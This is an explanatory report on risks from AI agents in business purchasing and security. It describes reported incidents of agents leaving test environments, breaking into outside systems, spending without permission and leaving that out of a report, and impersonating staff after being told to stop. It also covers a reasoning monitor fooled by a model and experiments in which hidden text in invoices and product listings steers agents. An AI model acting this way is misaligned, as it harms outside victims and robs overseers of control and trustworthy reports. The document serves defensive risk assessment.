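Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. But Claude submitted it on 18 July and Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, a delay the police department called "unacceptable".

In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour. It is also removing or fixing training tasks that reward models for working around restrictions. The new tools blocked all of the reported cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This is encouraging, but it was not a hard test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked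 like.

### WorkOS, October 2026

WorkOS sells software that businesses use to manage logins. On 30 October 2026, it noticed a flood of unauthorised requests to an internal tool used by its sales staff. Its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), described the event as part of a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gave a different explanation. A security researcher had been running hacking benchmarks with ARTEX, an AI framework for attacking computer systems, when the agent left its isolated environment. The researcher did not intend to access WorkOS. The agent first got into the tool on 25 October. On 30 October it copied records in bulk, including customers' contact details and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations.

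WorkOS learned that this was an accident from the researcher, who came forward before WorkOS had worked out the cause itself. An outside forensics firm then matched the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs. The researcher says they deleted the data and shared it with nobody. WorkOS has no obvious way to confirm the deletion, so it still had to treat the incident as a data breach and notify its customers.

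### How far the test cases apply to agents on sale

Unlike a purchasing department using an agent, the companies running these tests had deliberately lowered the safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. Anthropic tested its product safeguards on the three July incidents. The filters against hacking that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the checks on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.

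Both companies judged their own safeguards after the event. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness, missed the PyPI case because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the internet was simulated. A buyer whose vendor relies on one model to supervise another should ask whether the supervisor checks the agent's actions or mainly the agent's explanation of them.

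The second difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the agents to break into something, which nobody tells a purchasing agent to do. Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use for this reason. The October cases are some evidence against this, since a model that was only trying to finish a calculation ran commands on a university's server.

The models in these incidents were much the same as those in products. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits. Anthropic says the models in its main incidents included production models and had their normal safety training. PocketOS's agent ran on Opus 4.6, and an early version of that model had attacked an outsider in January.

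Newer models seem to exceed their authority less often. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The exercise was designed to tempt the model, so these rates aren't estimates for everyday work. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500, though it missed some cases. Neither the exercise nor the search measured how often a business agent oversteps in smaller ways, such as using a login it shouldn't.

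An article in Infosecurity Magazine lists conditions that make unintended hacking more likely: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final result counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and the measure of success doesn't include harm to others. These conditions are a better guide for buyers than either rate. All of them could hold for a purchasing agent during a parts shortage if its only goal was to keep the production line supplied. The company can change at least two of them by letting the agent report failure and giving it fewer tools.

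### Bad settings or bad behaviour?

In December 2025 a tool that AWS customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours. When the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Others have similarly explained most of the cases above as old failures of permissions and configuration, in which the AI is incidental. The Daily WTF asks why PocketOS stored such a powerful token in its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a faulty test environment had misled Claude.

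| Case | Fault in permissions or configuration | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token with unlimited power in a stored file; backups kept with the live data | Searched beyond its task, then found and used the token |
| Gym booking | Software that let one customer cancel another's place | Tried the flaw on a real person |
| Hugging Face | Exposed credentials; weak isolation at OpenAI | Found unknown security flaws and kept attacking for days |
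| PyPI package | A test environment left open to the internet | Explained away evidence that the internet was real |
| WorkOS | An internal tool open to the internet, with a guessable credential | Left its test environment and copied records in bulk |

In every case, a person could have prevented or limited the harm by fixing a fault. WorkOS accepts this about its own tool and lists four missing protections. So the sceptics are right that a company should start by fixing such faults.

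They are less convincing when they treat the agent as incidental. An ordinary program that lost its login would have left PocketOS's token in the file where it was stored. An administrator who gives such a program too much access mainly has to worry about bugs and thieves. Giving an agent the same access is more dangerous because the agent itself might misuse it when its usual method fails.

Two cases also fit the sceptical account poorly. The agents at OpenAI used flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, so an administrator couldn't have stopped them just by setting the permissions correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic now attributes its July incidents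 to both poor operational security and the models' behaviour, which is the more plausible reading of the evidence.

Clearer instructions can help, but they aren't enough. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Similar changes had far less effect on Mythos 5. An OWASP review of incidents concludes that written restrictions alone cannot reliably contain agents, according to SC Media. The review recommends narrower credentials and stronger network isolation, which work regardless of the model's behaviour.

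Better permissions inside a company don't fully protect the people outside it. Andrew hadn't misconfigured anything at the gym, and the person who lost a place on the waiting list had no dealings with him, OpenClaw or Anthropic. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's agents also got into an account on a service that OpenAI hasn't named and an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. A business whose agent uses suppliers' websites could accidentally cause this kind of harm and face legal claims for it.

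An organisation may not notice that an agent has broken into its systems. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that Claude had broken into, it reached only two of the first three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

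## How could an agent make purchases nobody authorised?

A purchasing agent can cause a loss without breaking into anything, because its job is to place orders. If the pump manufacturer's agent orders valves that nobody needs, the order looks the same in the system as one for valves the factory is waiting for.

Companies already have controls against bad purchases, because employees also make mistakes and commit fraud. Nanda, an adviser on purchasing software, points out in *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue* that these controls rely on a person clicking "approve". How well they work without that person depends on what has gone wrong.

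| Harm | Example at the pump manufacturer | Control that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An order nobody wanted | The agent reorders valves that are already on their way | Approval by the budget holder, and a check against stock and open orders |
| An order to the wrong supplier | Hidden text in a quotation leads the agent to pass over a cheaper supplier | A list of approved suppliers, and a comparison of quotations outside the agent |
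| A wrong quantity or price | The agent orders 4,000 valves instead of 400 | Limits in the order system, checked against past orders and the contract before the order goes out |
| A payment to a changed bank account | A forged letter leads the agent to replace the valve supplier's account number | A phone call to the supplier, on a number already on file, before anyone edits the supplier master record |
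| Approval of an unfit supplier | A new supplier claims a safety certificate it doesn't hold | A check of the evidence by someone independent, before the supplier joins the approved list |

Spending limits do little to stop payments to a changed bank account, since the company may be paying for goods it wanted. Approving an unfit supplier may cost nothing at first, but every later order to that supplier passes the approved-list check.

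### What a three-way match misses

The best-known purchasing control is the three-way match, which compares the order, the delivery receipt and the invoice. It catches a supplier who delivers 300 valves and bills for 400, or who charges more than the agreed price. It is much less useful when the order itself is wrong.

Suppose the agent orders 4,000 valves at $30 each when the factory needs 400. The supplier accepts the order and makes the valves. If the warehouse records receiving all 4,000, the three documents agree and the company pays $120,000 instead of $12,000. If the warehouse refuses the delivery, there is no receipt, so the match fails and stops the payment. By then the supplier has already made the valves, and the company may still be legally required to pay for them.

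The match doesn't detect a changed bank account, because it compares only goods, quantities and prices. Suppose the agent correctly orders 400 valves, the warehouse receives 400 and the supplier bills for 400. The match passes, and the company sends $12,000 to whatever account is in the supplier master record. If a forged letter has led the agent to change that account, a thief gets the money and the real supplier goes unpaid. Nanda calls this the AI version of business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses by email as a supplier or manager to redirect a payment. An agent can also store a false payee in its own memory, as the shopping assistant in CarryoverBench did.

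The match becomes weaker still if one agent produces several of the documents, which breaks the separation of duties rule. Nanda has seen companies break this rule with human staff, even after auditors flagged the problem. Violations by an agent can be harder to spot because agents often run under service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, and the reports that look for conflicting duties may leave these accounts out.

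Nanda recommends treating the agent like a new employee. It gets its own identity, an approval limit, and access only to certain suppliers, budgets and types of goods. It can draft orders but needs separate approval to commit them. Some warning signs, such as an unusual number of orders or an invoice approved before the goods could have arrived, should stop the agent automatically instead of just raising an alert. Unusually low prices also need checking, because an agent might treat a price 30% below last quarter's as a bargain, while a human buyer would wonder what was wrong with the goods.

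### The Five Eyes scenario

The confused-deputy example in the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 also shows how purchasing controls can fail. The scenario is hypothetical, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not present it as based on a real case. In full, it runs as follows:

1. An organisation gives an agent the job of handling procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid delays, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
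2. The organisation reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
3. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.
4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and, through it, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its work, which delays discovery.

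If the order system checks prices against the contract, an attacker who can rewrite the contract can make an inflated price look correct. So an agent that places orders or approves payments should not be able to edit the records the company uses to check those orders and payments, including contracts, the approved-supplier list and the supplier master record.

The agencies recommend dividing the work among agents so that one reads and another acts. Several agents would have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person would also have to approve those with high stakes. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

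Dividing the work among several agents can make errors harder to trace. In another hypothetical case from the agencies, several agents jointly approve payments, and one payment turns out to be wrong. Nobody can tell which agent caused the error because each made only part of the decision and the logs are scattered. The agencies recommend a single log of everything that passes between the agents. A purchasing department would need such a log anyway to show an auditor who approved what.

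### How much could an agent spend before someone stops it?

Many companies let junior buyers place small orders without approval. Giving an agent the same limit is riskier because it can place orders much faster than a person. For example, an agent might be allowed to place orders of up to $5,000 without approval. If something goes wrong and it places 40 orders an hour for six hours before someone stops it, it will have placed 240 orders worth up to $1.2 million in total, each within its limit.

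The general formula for the largest possible exposure, *E*, is

*E* = *L* × *r* × *t*

where *L* is the limit per order, *r* is the number of orders per hour and *t* is the number of hours before someone stops the agent. A cumulative cap limits the total for a period as well as the size of each order. With a cap of *C* dollars a day, the exposure is whichever is smaller, *L* × *r* × *t* or *C* × *d*, where *d* is the number of calendar days the problem touches. A cap of $25,000 a day would stop the agent after five full-size orders, or about seven and a half minutes.

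| Change to the example | Largest exposure |
|---|---|
| None | $1,200,000 |
| Halve the limit per order to $2,500 | $600,000 |
| Stop the agent after three hours instead of six | $600,000 |
| Add a cap of $25,000 a day | $25,000 |
| Same cap, but the six hours run past midnight | $50,000 |
| Same cap, but nobody notices for 30 days | $750,000 |

The last row shows that a daily cap buys time but doesn't replace someone looking at the orders. A monthly cap would help too.

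The cap has to count orders when the agent issues them, because the company is already committed by the time it pays. It should cover all agents that draw on the same budget, since ten agents with a $25,000 cap each could spend $250,000. The order system should enforce the cap, because an agent can lose or misread a limit that exists only in its instructions. A busy day of legitimate orders will also reach the cap, so someone has to be available to raise it.

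A cumulative cap also deals with split orders. Human buyers sometimes split an order to avoid asking for approval, and an agent told to keep the production line supplied might do the same. If it needed $20,000 of parts and had a limit of $5,000 per order, it could place four orders.

Accidental errors can build up in the same way. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* describes a hypothetical agent that reads duplicated demand data and orders too much. Each order could look normal to someone who assumed the data were right. The law firm recommends limits on volume as well as dollar value, above which the agent must refer the decision to a person.

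The formula gives an upper limit on the value of the orders. Actual losses would be lower if suppliers accepted cancellations, and higher if the company had to pay for storage. The formula doesn't cover a changed bank account, which can cause losses even if the agent places no extra orders. In that case, the company could lose everything it pays the supplier before someone notices. If the pump manufacturer pays its valve supplier $80,000 a month and the supplier complains after two missed payments, the loss is $160,000.

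### Tests with hostile supplier documents

Experiments can test whether a supplier's document could set off such orders. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) pitted language models against each other in 21 office tasks, several of them similar to purchasing. One model, the attacker, wrote hostile text for a document that another model, the defender, read while doing the task. The attacker had up to 15 attempts per contest and could learn from the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, which gave 45 contests per task.

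| Task | What the attacker wrote | What counted as a successful attack | Successes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking | An invoice | An order for more than 10,000 of any item | 0 |
| Vendor assessment | One answer in a questionnaire | A security score of at least 70 for the vendor | 7 |
| Expense review | The reason for an expense | Automatic approval | 2 |
| Shipping labels | Handling notes | A planted delivery address on the label | 1 |
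| Checking vendor email | The email | A "safe" rating, with a planted web domain in the output | 3 |
| Meeting notes | Part of the transcript | A planted account number in a to-do item | 7 |

The restocking result is good news, but with only 45 contests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%. For any one model, with 15 contests, it could be as high as 20%. The test also counted only orders above 10,000 units, so an agent that ordered 4,000 valves instead of 400 would have passed.

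All seven successful attacks in the vendor assessment were against Gemini. Success also depended on which model was attacking. Gemini succeeded in all five attacks on itself, Opus in two of five and GPT-5.4 in none. In a later experiment, Jain and colleagues told the defending models to distrust late additions that contradicted the main document. Successful attacks on the vendor assessment fell from six in 45 to one, but the numbers are too small to be sure that the instruction was the cause.

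Planting the account number was much more successful when the researchers ran more contests. With Opus as the attacker, the number reached the to-do list in 25 of 60 contests against Opus, 30 of 60 against GPT-5.4 and 55 of 60 against Gemini. A to-do item such as "investigate the transfer" also counted, so these results don't mean the models would have sent money to the account. They do show how a stranger's account number can end up in a company's own paperwork, where it may look more trustworthy than it did in the original document.

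Across all 21 tasks, the attackers' success rate rose from 0% on the first attempt to 8% after 15 attempts against Opus, from 0% to 10% against GPT-5.4, and from 1% to 17% against Gemini. On three tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that couldn't won none. A company could therefore limit how often a supplier may resubmit a questionnaire, and avoid revealing how the agent scored it.

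*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports much higher success rates in a simpler procurement test. A model had to read a supplier's quotation and enter the details in a standard form. Hostile instructions succeeded in 62.8% of trials. Instructions to enter false information were the most effective, at 74%.

That average depends heavily on the choice of models. Three of the five were small open-weight models, which followed the hostile instruction in more than 80% of trials across the study's six tasks. GPT-4o, an older model, did so in 56%, and Claude Sonnet in 11% (the paper gives its version as both 4.6 and 5). Half of the trials placed the instruction in the prompt, which a supplier normally can't reach. The average across all tasks fell from 73% to 57% when the instruction was in the document.

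Even the best model, Claude, accepted false information in 45% of trials, although it resisted nearly every other kind of attack. GPT-4o accepted it every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction to a fact looks like a normal request, whereas an order to ignore earlier instructions looks suspicious. In one procurement trial, Claude noticed an instruction to change the quoted price to one cent, ignored it and entered the real total of $11,040. A more plausible price might have been harder to spot. Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against more than one source, which for a quotation could mean the contract or the last order.

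Neither study involved a real order. In *Adaptive Adversaries* the models only wrote text, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* measured what went into a form. An order system with quantity and price limits might have rejected the results.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

Payment companies are working on ways to prove that an agent had permission to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses three digitally signed records, called mandates. The first states what the user wants, the second lists the exact items and price, and the third authorises the payment. If anyone alters a mandate after the user signs it, the change can be detected.

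In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested what happens if someone misleads the agent before the signing. They built a shopping system on AP2, with agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it ten times for outdoor basketball shoes, and it gave sensible suggestions. They then hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first, and asked ten more times. That product came first every time. In six of the ten trials, this plainly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand.

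The signatures remained valid throughout because they protect the order from changes after approval and don't cover how the agent chose the product. In another test, Debi and colleagues posed as a user and asked for other people's stored details, which the system disclosed in two of ten trials.

This was a small test of one older model, and it measured rankings, not completed purchases. The version of AP2 tested also asks a person to approve the basket before payment. A careful shopper would notice the wrong brand, but someone approving their fortieth order of the day might not, and when an agent buys unattended, nobody checks the basket.

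Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that if a purchase is disputed, AP2's signed records can show what information each party saw, but they don't help a buyer whose agent bought something unapproved. Nanda adds that business software from SAP and Oracle does not issue AP2 mandates, so a company can't yet require one for each purchase order the way it requires a manager's approval.

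### Buying in a simulated market

An agent can choose the wrong supplier even without any hidden text. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers bought from agents for up to 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

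Every model tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer without waiting to compare it with others. Answering first gave a seller an advantage ten to thirty times greater than offering better quality did. A valve supplier with a fast automated reply could therefore win the pump manufacturer's orders without being cheaper or better. Every order would still go to an approved supplier for goods the factory needed.

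Purchasing departments have long guarded against this by collecting several quotations before choosing. The order system could hold all offers until a deadline and then give them to the agent together. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this approach, but one of their results suggests it might work. When the stronger models saw three identical businesses in a list of search results, they chose each about equally often.

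When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, the value customers got fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Businesses in the experiment could also lie in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented reviews, and others included prompt injections, such as a false warning that competitors were under investigation. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

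### Agents that ran real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, have let agents trade with real money. In Project Vend, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money in the first phase, in early 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, which used newer models and better tools.

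Claudius could research suppliers in that phase, but Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. Human checks turned out to be necessary. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius was ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire.

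Anthropic also had a second agent, Seymour Cash, supervise Claudius as its "CEO". Claudius needed Cash's approval for financial decisions. Cash refused more than 100 requests for generous treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. If a company replaces a human approver with a second agent that runs on the same model as the first, both agents are likely to miss the same things.

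Procedures helped more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer waits but more realistic promises. But the shop was still easy to cheat. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test it, they talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

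Andon Labs has since given agents more freedom. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company gave Luna, an agent running on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card to run a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the shop's bathroom, then mistook them for stock and put them on sale. By September the shop was losing money fast, and a visiting reporter found no customers.

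An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists purchases including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Mona also bought 120 eggs although the café has no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona sometimes ordered too much bread and sometimes ordered it too late to get any.

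Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks that Mona lost track of old orders in the same way that Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction, and so could order the same thing again. If she is right, a simple remedy would be for the order system to check each new order against stock and open orders, since that check doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left. The napkins were a small part of the loss, and PBS's *The barista is human* reports that much of the money went on one-time set-up costs.

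Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After staff told it to stop, it did the same thing again under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. If an agent can send email in a manager's name, an email from that manager is no longer good evidence that the manager approved an order. Approvals need to come through a system that the agent can't write to.

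Luna and Mona had permission to buy, so their purchases were more unwanted than unauthorised. Their owners were also looking for mistakes, and gave them far more freedom than a sensible company would. Still, these two cases are the best evidence so far of what agents do with a real budget. The most common failure was buying too much of something cheap.

### Has this happened to a business?

The public evidence on unauthorised purchases by agents consists of scenarios, experiments and a few consumer cases. It includes no well-documented case of a company's purchasing agent placing an unauthorised order in normal business.

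The closest report of this happening to a business offers very little evidence. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises*, another AI-generated summary from its incident monitor, states that agents such as OpenClaw have made unauthorised credit card purchases and that incidents have occurred in Taiwan, but it names no company, amount or date.

A better-documented case comes from a laboratory. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency from a wallet without permission and left the spending out of its report. For a purchasing department, the omission is more worrying than the spending, because a company that relies on an agent's own summary of its purchases could miss the unauthorised ones. The company should take the list of purchases from its order system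 and its bank instead.

In the clearest consumer case, which involved a sale, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer in September 2026 for a keyboard belonging to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Robb had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but thought it would still ask him about each offer. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer. An employee who buys for a company could make the same mistake with a setting that allows all future orders.

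Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays advice that consumers give an agent its own bank account with a limited balance. The balance caps the agent's total spending, and the agent can't get around the cap by persuasion. A small business without an elaborate order system could do the same with a prepaid card.

Some people expect real cases to follow. Jamison (2026) predicts this in the title of *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend*. Jordan Mauriello of the IT company SHI expects "a lot of horror stories" before banks and software makers build proper limits, according to IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026). These are opinions, but the experiments make them plausible.

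The lack of cases so far is only weak evidence that purchasing agents are safe. In March 2026, Agustin Huerta of the IT company Globant told IT Brew that few organisations gave agents much freedom to act, and that most agents only retrieved information or drafted text. That is changing. Foley & Lardner report that Walmart already uses agents to restock its fulfilment network autonomously. Companies also have little reason to publicise mistaken purchases. Many laws require them to report the loss of personal data, but a company that orders 3,000 gloves by mistake can usually return them or write them off without telling anyone.

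## Are vendor agents riskier than agents built in-house?

Building an agent in-house removes the agent vendor as a supplier, but most other suppliers remain, because an in-house agent usually runs on an outside company's model and on packages that strangers maintain. The organization also takes on the security work the vendor would have done. The published evidence doesn't show that either choice is safer in general. How much access the agent has and whether the organization has people who can secure and monitor it probably matter more than who built it.

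### From bought to built

A company can get an agent in at least five ways:

1. Vendor-hosted: the agent runs on the vendor's computers and reaches the buyer's systems over the internet, as Drift did.
2. Vendor's agent in the buyer's cloud: the vendor supplies the software, which runs in a cloud account that the buyer controls.
3. Built on a vendor's platform: the buyer assembles an agent from ready-made parts, as with HubSpot's Breeze.
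4. Self-coded on a hosted model: the buyer's programmers write the agent, which sends its requests to a model provider.
5. Self-run with an open-weight model: the buyer runs both the agent and a downloaded model on its own machines.

The table gives the usual division of control, though a contract or a particular product can change it.

| Set-up | Credentials | Instructions | Model changes | Logs | Off switch |
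|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | Vendor stores them; buyer can cancel them | Vendor; buyer adjusts settings | Vendor or model provider | Vendor keeps the agent's; buyer keeps those of its own systems | Vendor; buyer can cut off access |
| Vendor's agent in buyer's cloud | Buyer | Mostly vendor | Vendor, though buyer may be able to delay updates | Buyer, if the software records enough | Buyer |
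| Built on vendor's platform | Platform stores them; buyer chooses which to connect | Buyer, on top of the vendor's | Vendor; buyer may choose from a list | Platform; buyer sees what it displays | Both |
| Self-coded, hosted model | Buyer | Buyer | Model provider; buyer chooses among current versions | Buyer; provider may also keep prompts | Buyer |
| Self-run, open-weight model | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |

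Control of the model is the hardest to get. Programmers who write their own agent can test it on one version of a hosted model, but the provider can later retire that version. Only a company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the same model for as long as it likes. That model may be easier to trick, as were the small ones that Watson and colleagues tested. Larger open-weight models may be harder to trick, but they need expensive hardware.

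A buyer can usually cut off a vendor-hosted agent's access to the buyer's systems by cancelling the agent's token. But the agent keeps running on the vendor's computers, with any data it has already copied. If the vendor also hosts the buyer's records, the buyer has only the controls that the vendor provides.

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* argues that agents have removed the distinction between suppliers and insiders, since a vendor's agent with an access token can act much like an employee. This is a good reason to put the same limits on vendor and in-house agents. But the distinction still matters once something goes wrong, because it determines who can read the agent's logs and who can change its instructions.

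### Why a vendor's agent may be riskier

The pump manufacturer can see that its vendor-hosted agent changed a delivery date, because the order system records the change. But the manufacturer usually can't see everything the model read beforehand, so it may struggle to tell a misreading from an attack. It also can't test the vendor's changes before they take effect. If the vendor switches models, an agent that passed the manufacturer's tests last month may handle the same email differently.

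Vendors also bring in their own suppliers. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a marketing agent with access to customer records that adds a forecasting agent to improve its recommendations. The forecasting agent also gets access to the records, although the buyer has no contract covering it. *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity* (2026), by the US privacy think tank FPF, points out that these supply chains are often deeper and harder to see into than those of ordinary software, because they include models and training data as well as code. A company that builds its own agent can choose its direct suppliers but has little say over who supplies them.

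A vendor's agent can be safer for an individual buyer despite the most familiar argument against vendors, which is that one breach can reach hundreds of customers, as it did at Salesloft. Suppose a vendor with 500 customers has a 0.5% chance of a serious breach each year, while a company that builds its own agent has a 1% chance because of its programmers' mistakes. If all 500 companies used the vendor, an average of 2.5 a year would suffer a breach through their agent, compared with five if they all built their own. Each company would be better off with the vendor, even though a breach there would hit all 500 at once and leave them competing for the same investigators.

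The weak point in this reasoning is the 0.5%, which is invented. A criminal who can reach 500 companies through one break-in has good reason to try much harder, so a vendor must be much better defended than its customers just to be equally safe. Some vendors clearly aren't that well defended. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) relays a finding from the telecoms company Verizon that, among suppliers whose cloud accounts had missing or weak multi-factor login (the second check after a password), only 23% had fully fixed the problem.

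A vendor's commercial interests can also conflict with its customers' safety. Stored conversations are useful to a vendor but give a thief more to steal, as Cursor and Notion found. A cheaper model increases the vendor's profit, and an agent that rarely asks for confirmation looks better in a sales demonstration. A vendor that earned fees from suppliers would have a reason to let its purchasing agent favour them. This last conflict is hypothetical, but a buyer would struggle to detect it because each order would look normal.

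### Why a vendor's agent may be safer

A mid-sized manufacturer might have two programmers who could build a purchasing agent. They would also have to secure it, monitor it and respond when it failed at night, whereas a large vendor can hire specialists for each job. An in-house agent also depends on its builders staying. Palo Alto Networks warns that when a developer leaves, their employer may abandon the agent but forget to cancel its credentials.

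Many companies seem unready to protect those credentials. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that only 46% of the breached organisations in IBM's sample secured the service accounts, keys and other machine credentials in their AI systems. Buying an agent won't solve this problem, since a company still has to manage the tokens it issues to vendors. But if it builds an agent, it also has to store the agent's credentials safely.

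A vendor can learn from an attack on one customer and protect the rest. When Salesforce added confirmation steps to its standard Agentforce actions, customers didn't each have to identify the danger themselves, but the change didn't cover actions they had built.

Vendors can also get repairs to customers faster. A company that runs someone else's software on its own machines stays exposed until the maker writes a fix and the company's staff install it. According to Hive Security (2026), a small blog that summarises Verizon's figures, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were already known to be using, up from 32 days a year earlier. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of such cases. When the vendor hosts the agent, one repair protects every customer at once. That repair can still be slow, and Microsoft took about four months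 to finish fixing EchoLeak.

If the flaw is in code the company wrote itself, its own staff have to find it as well as fix it. Outside researchers discovered EchoLeak and ForcedLeak in products that thousands of companies use, but few will ever examine an agent that exists at one pump manufacturer. The manufacturer also has no vendor to hold to a contract if the agent causes a loss.

Figures on where companies keep their data don't show whether vendor agents are riskier than agents built in-house. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that 30% of breaches involved data on a company's own premises, more than in any other location. IBM points out that patching and access there depend entirely on the company's own IT staff. But these breaches were the cheapest, at an average of $4.56 million, compared with $5.38 million for data in a public cloud. Neither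 figure separates software written by vendors from software built in-house, and companies that keep data on their premises may differ from the others in many ways.

### One hostile invoice in two set-ups

Suppose a criminal takes over the valve supplier's mailbox and sends the pump manufacturer a realistic invoice. Hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to replace the supplier's bank account number in the supplier master record. In this example, the agent has permission to make that change, though it never should.

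| Stage | Vendor-hosted agent | Agent the manufacturer coded on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the invoice | The vendor's filter may recognise text from an attack on another customer | The manufacturer has only the filters it installed and the model's own training |
| Noticing the change | The manufacturer sees a new account number; the vendor sees the agent's steps but may not know that the number is false | One team can see both, if anyone is looking |
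| Stopping the agent | The manufacturer cancels the token and asks the vendor to stop the agent | The manufacturer cancels the token and stops the agent |
| Finding the cause | The vendor has to supply its records of what the model read and did | The manufacturer reads its own logs, if its programmers set them up |
| Fixing the weakness | The vendor changes the agent for every customer, on its own schedule | The programmers can change it that day, with nobody else's experience to draw on |
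| Finding other victims | The vendor can search all its customers' records for the same text | The manufacturer can search only its own |

According to SupplyChainBrain, investigators of such an attack need to find out what the agent read, which of its instructions the hostile text overrode, and which internal functions it tried to use. With the vendor-hosted agent, the manufacturer has the invoice in its mailbox and the new account number in its finance records, but it may need the vendor's records to prove that the invoice led to the change. If the next payments are due before those records arrive, the manufacturer has to hold the payments without knowing what caused the change.

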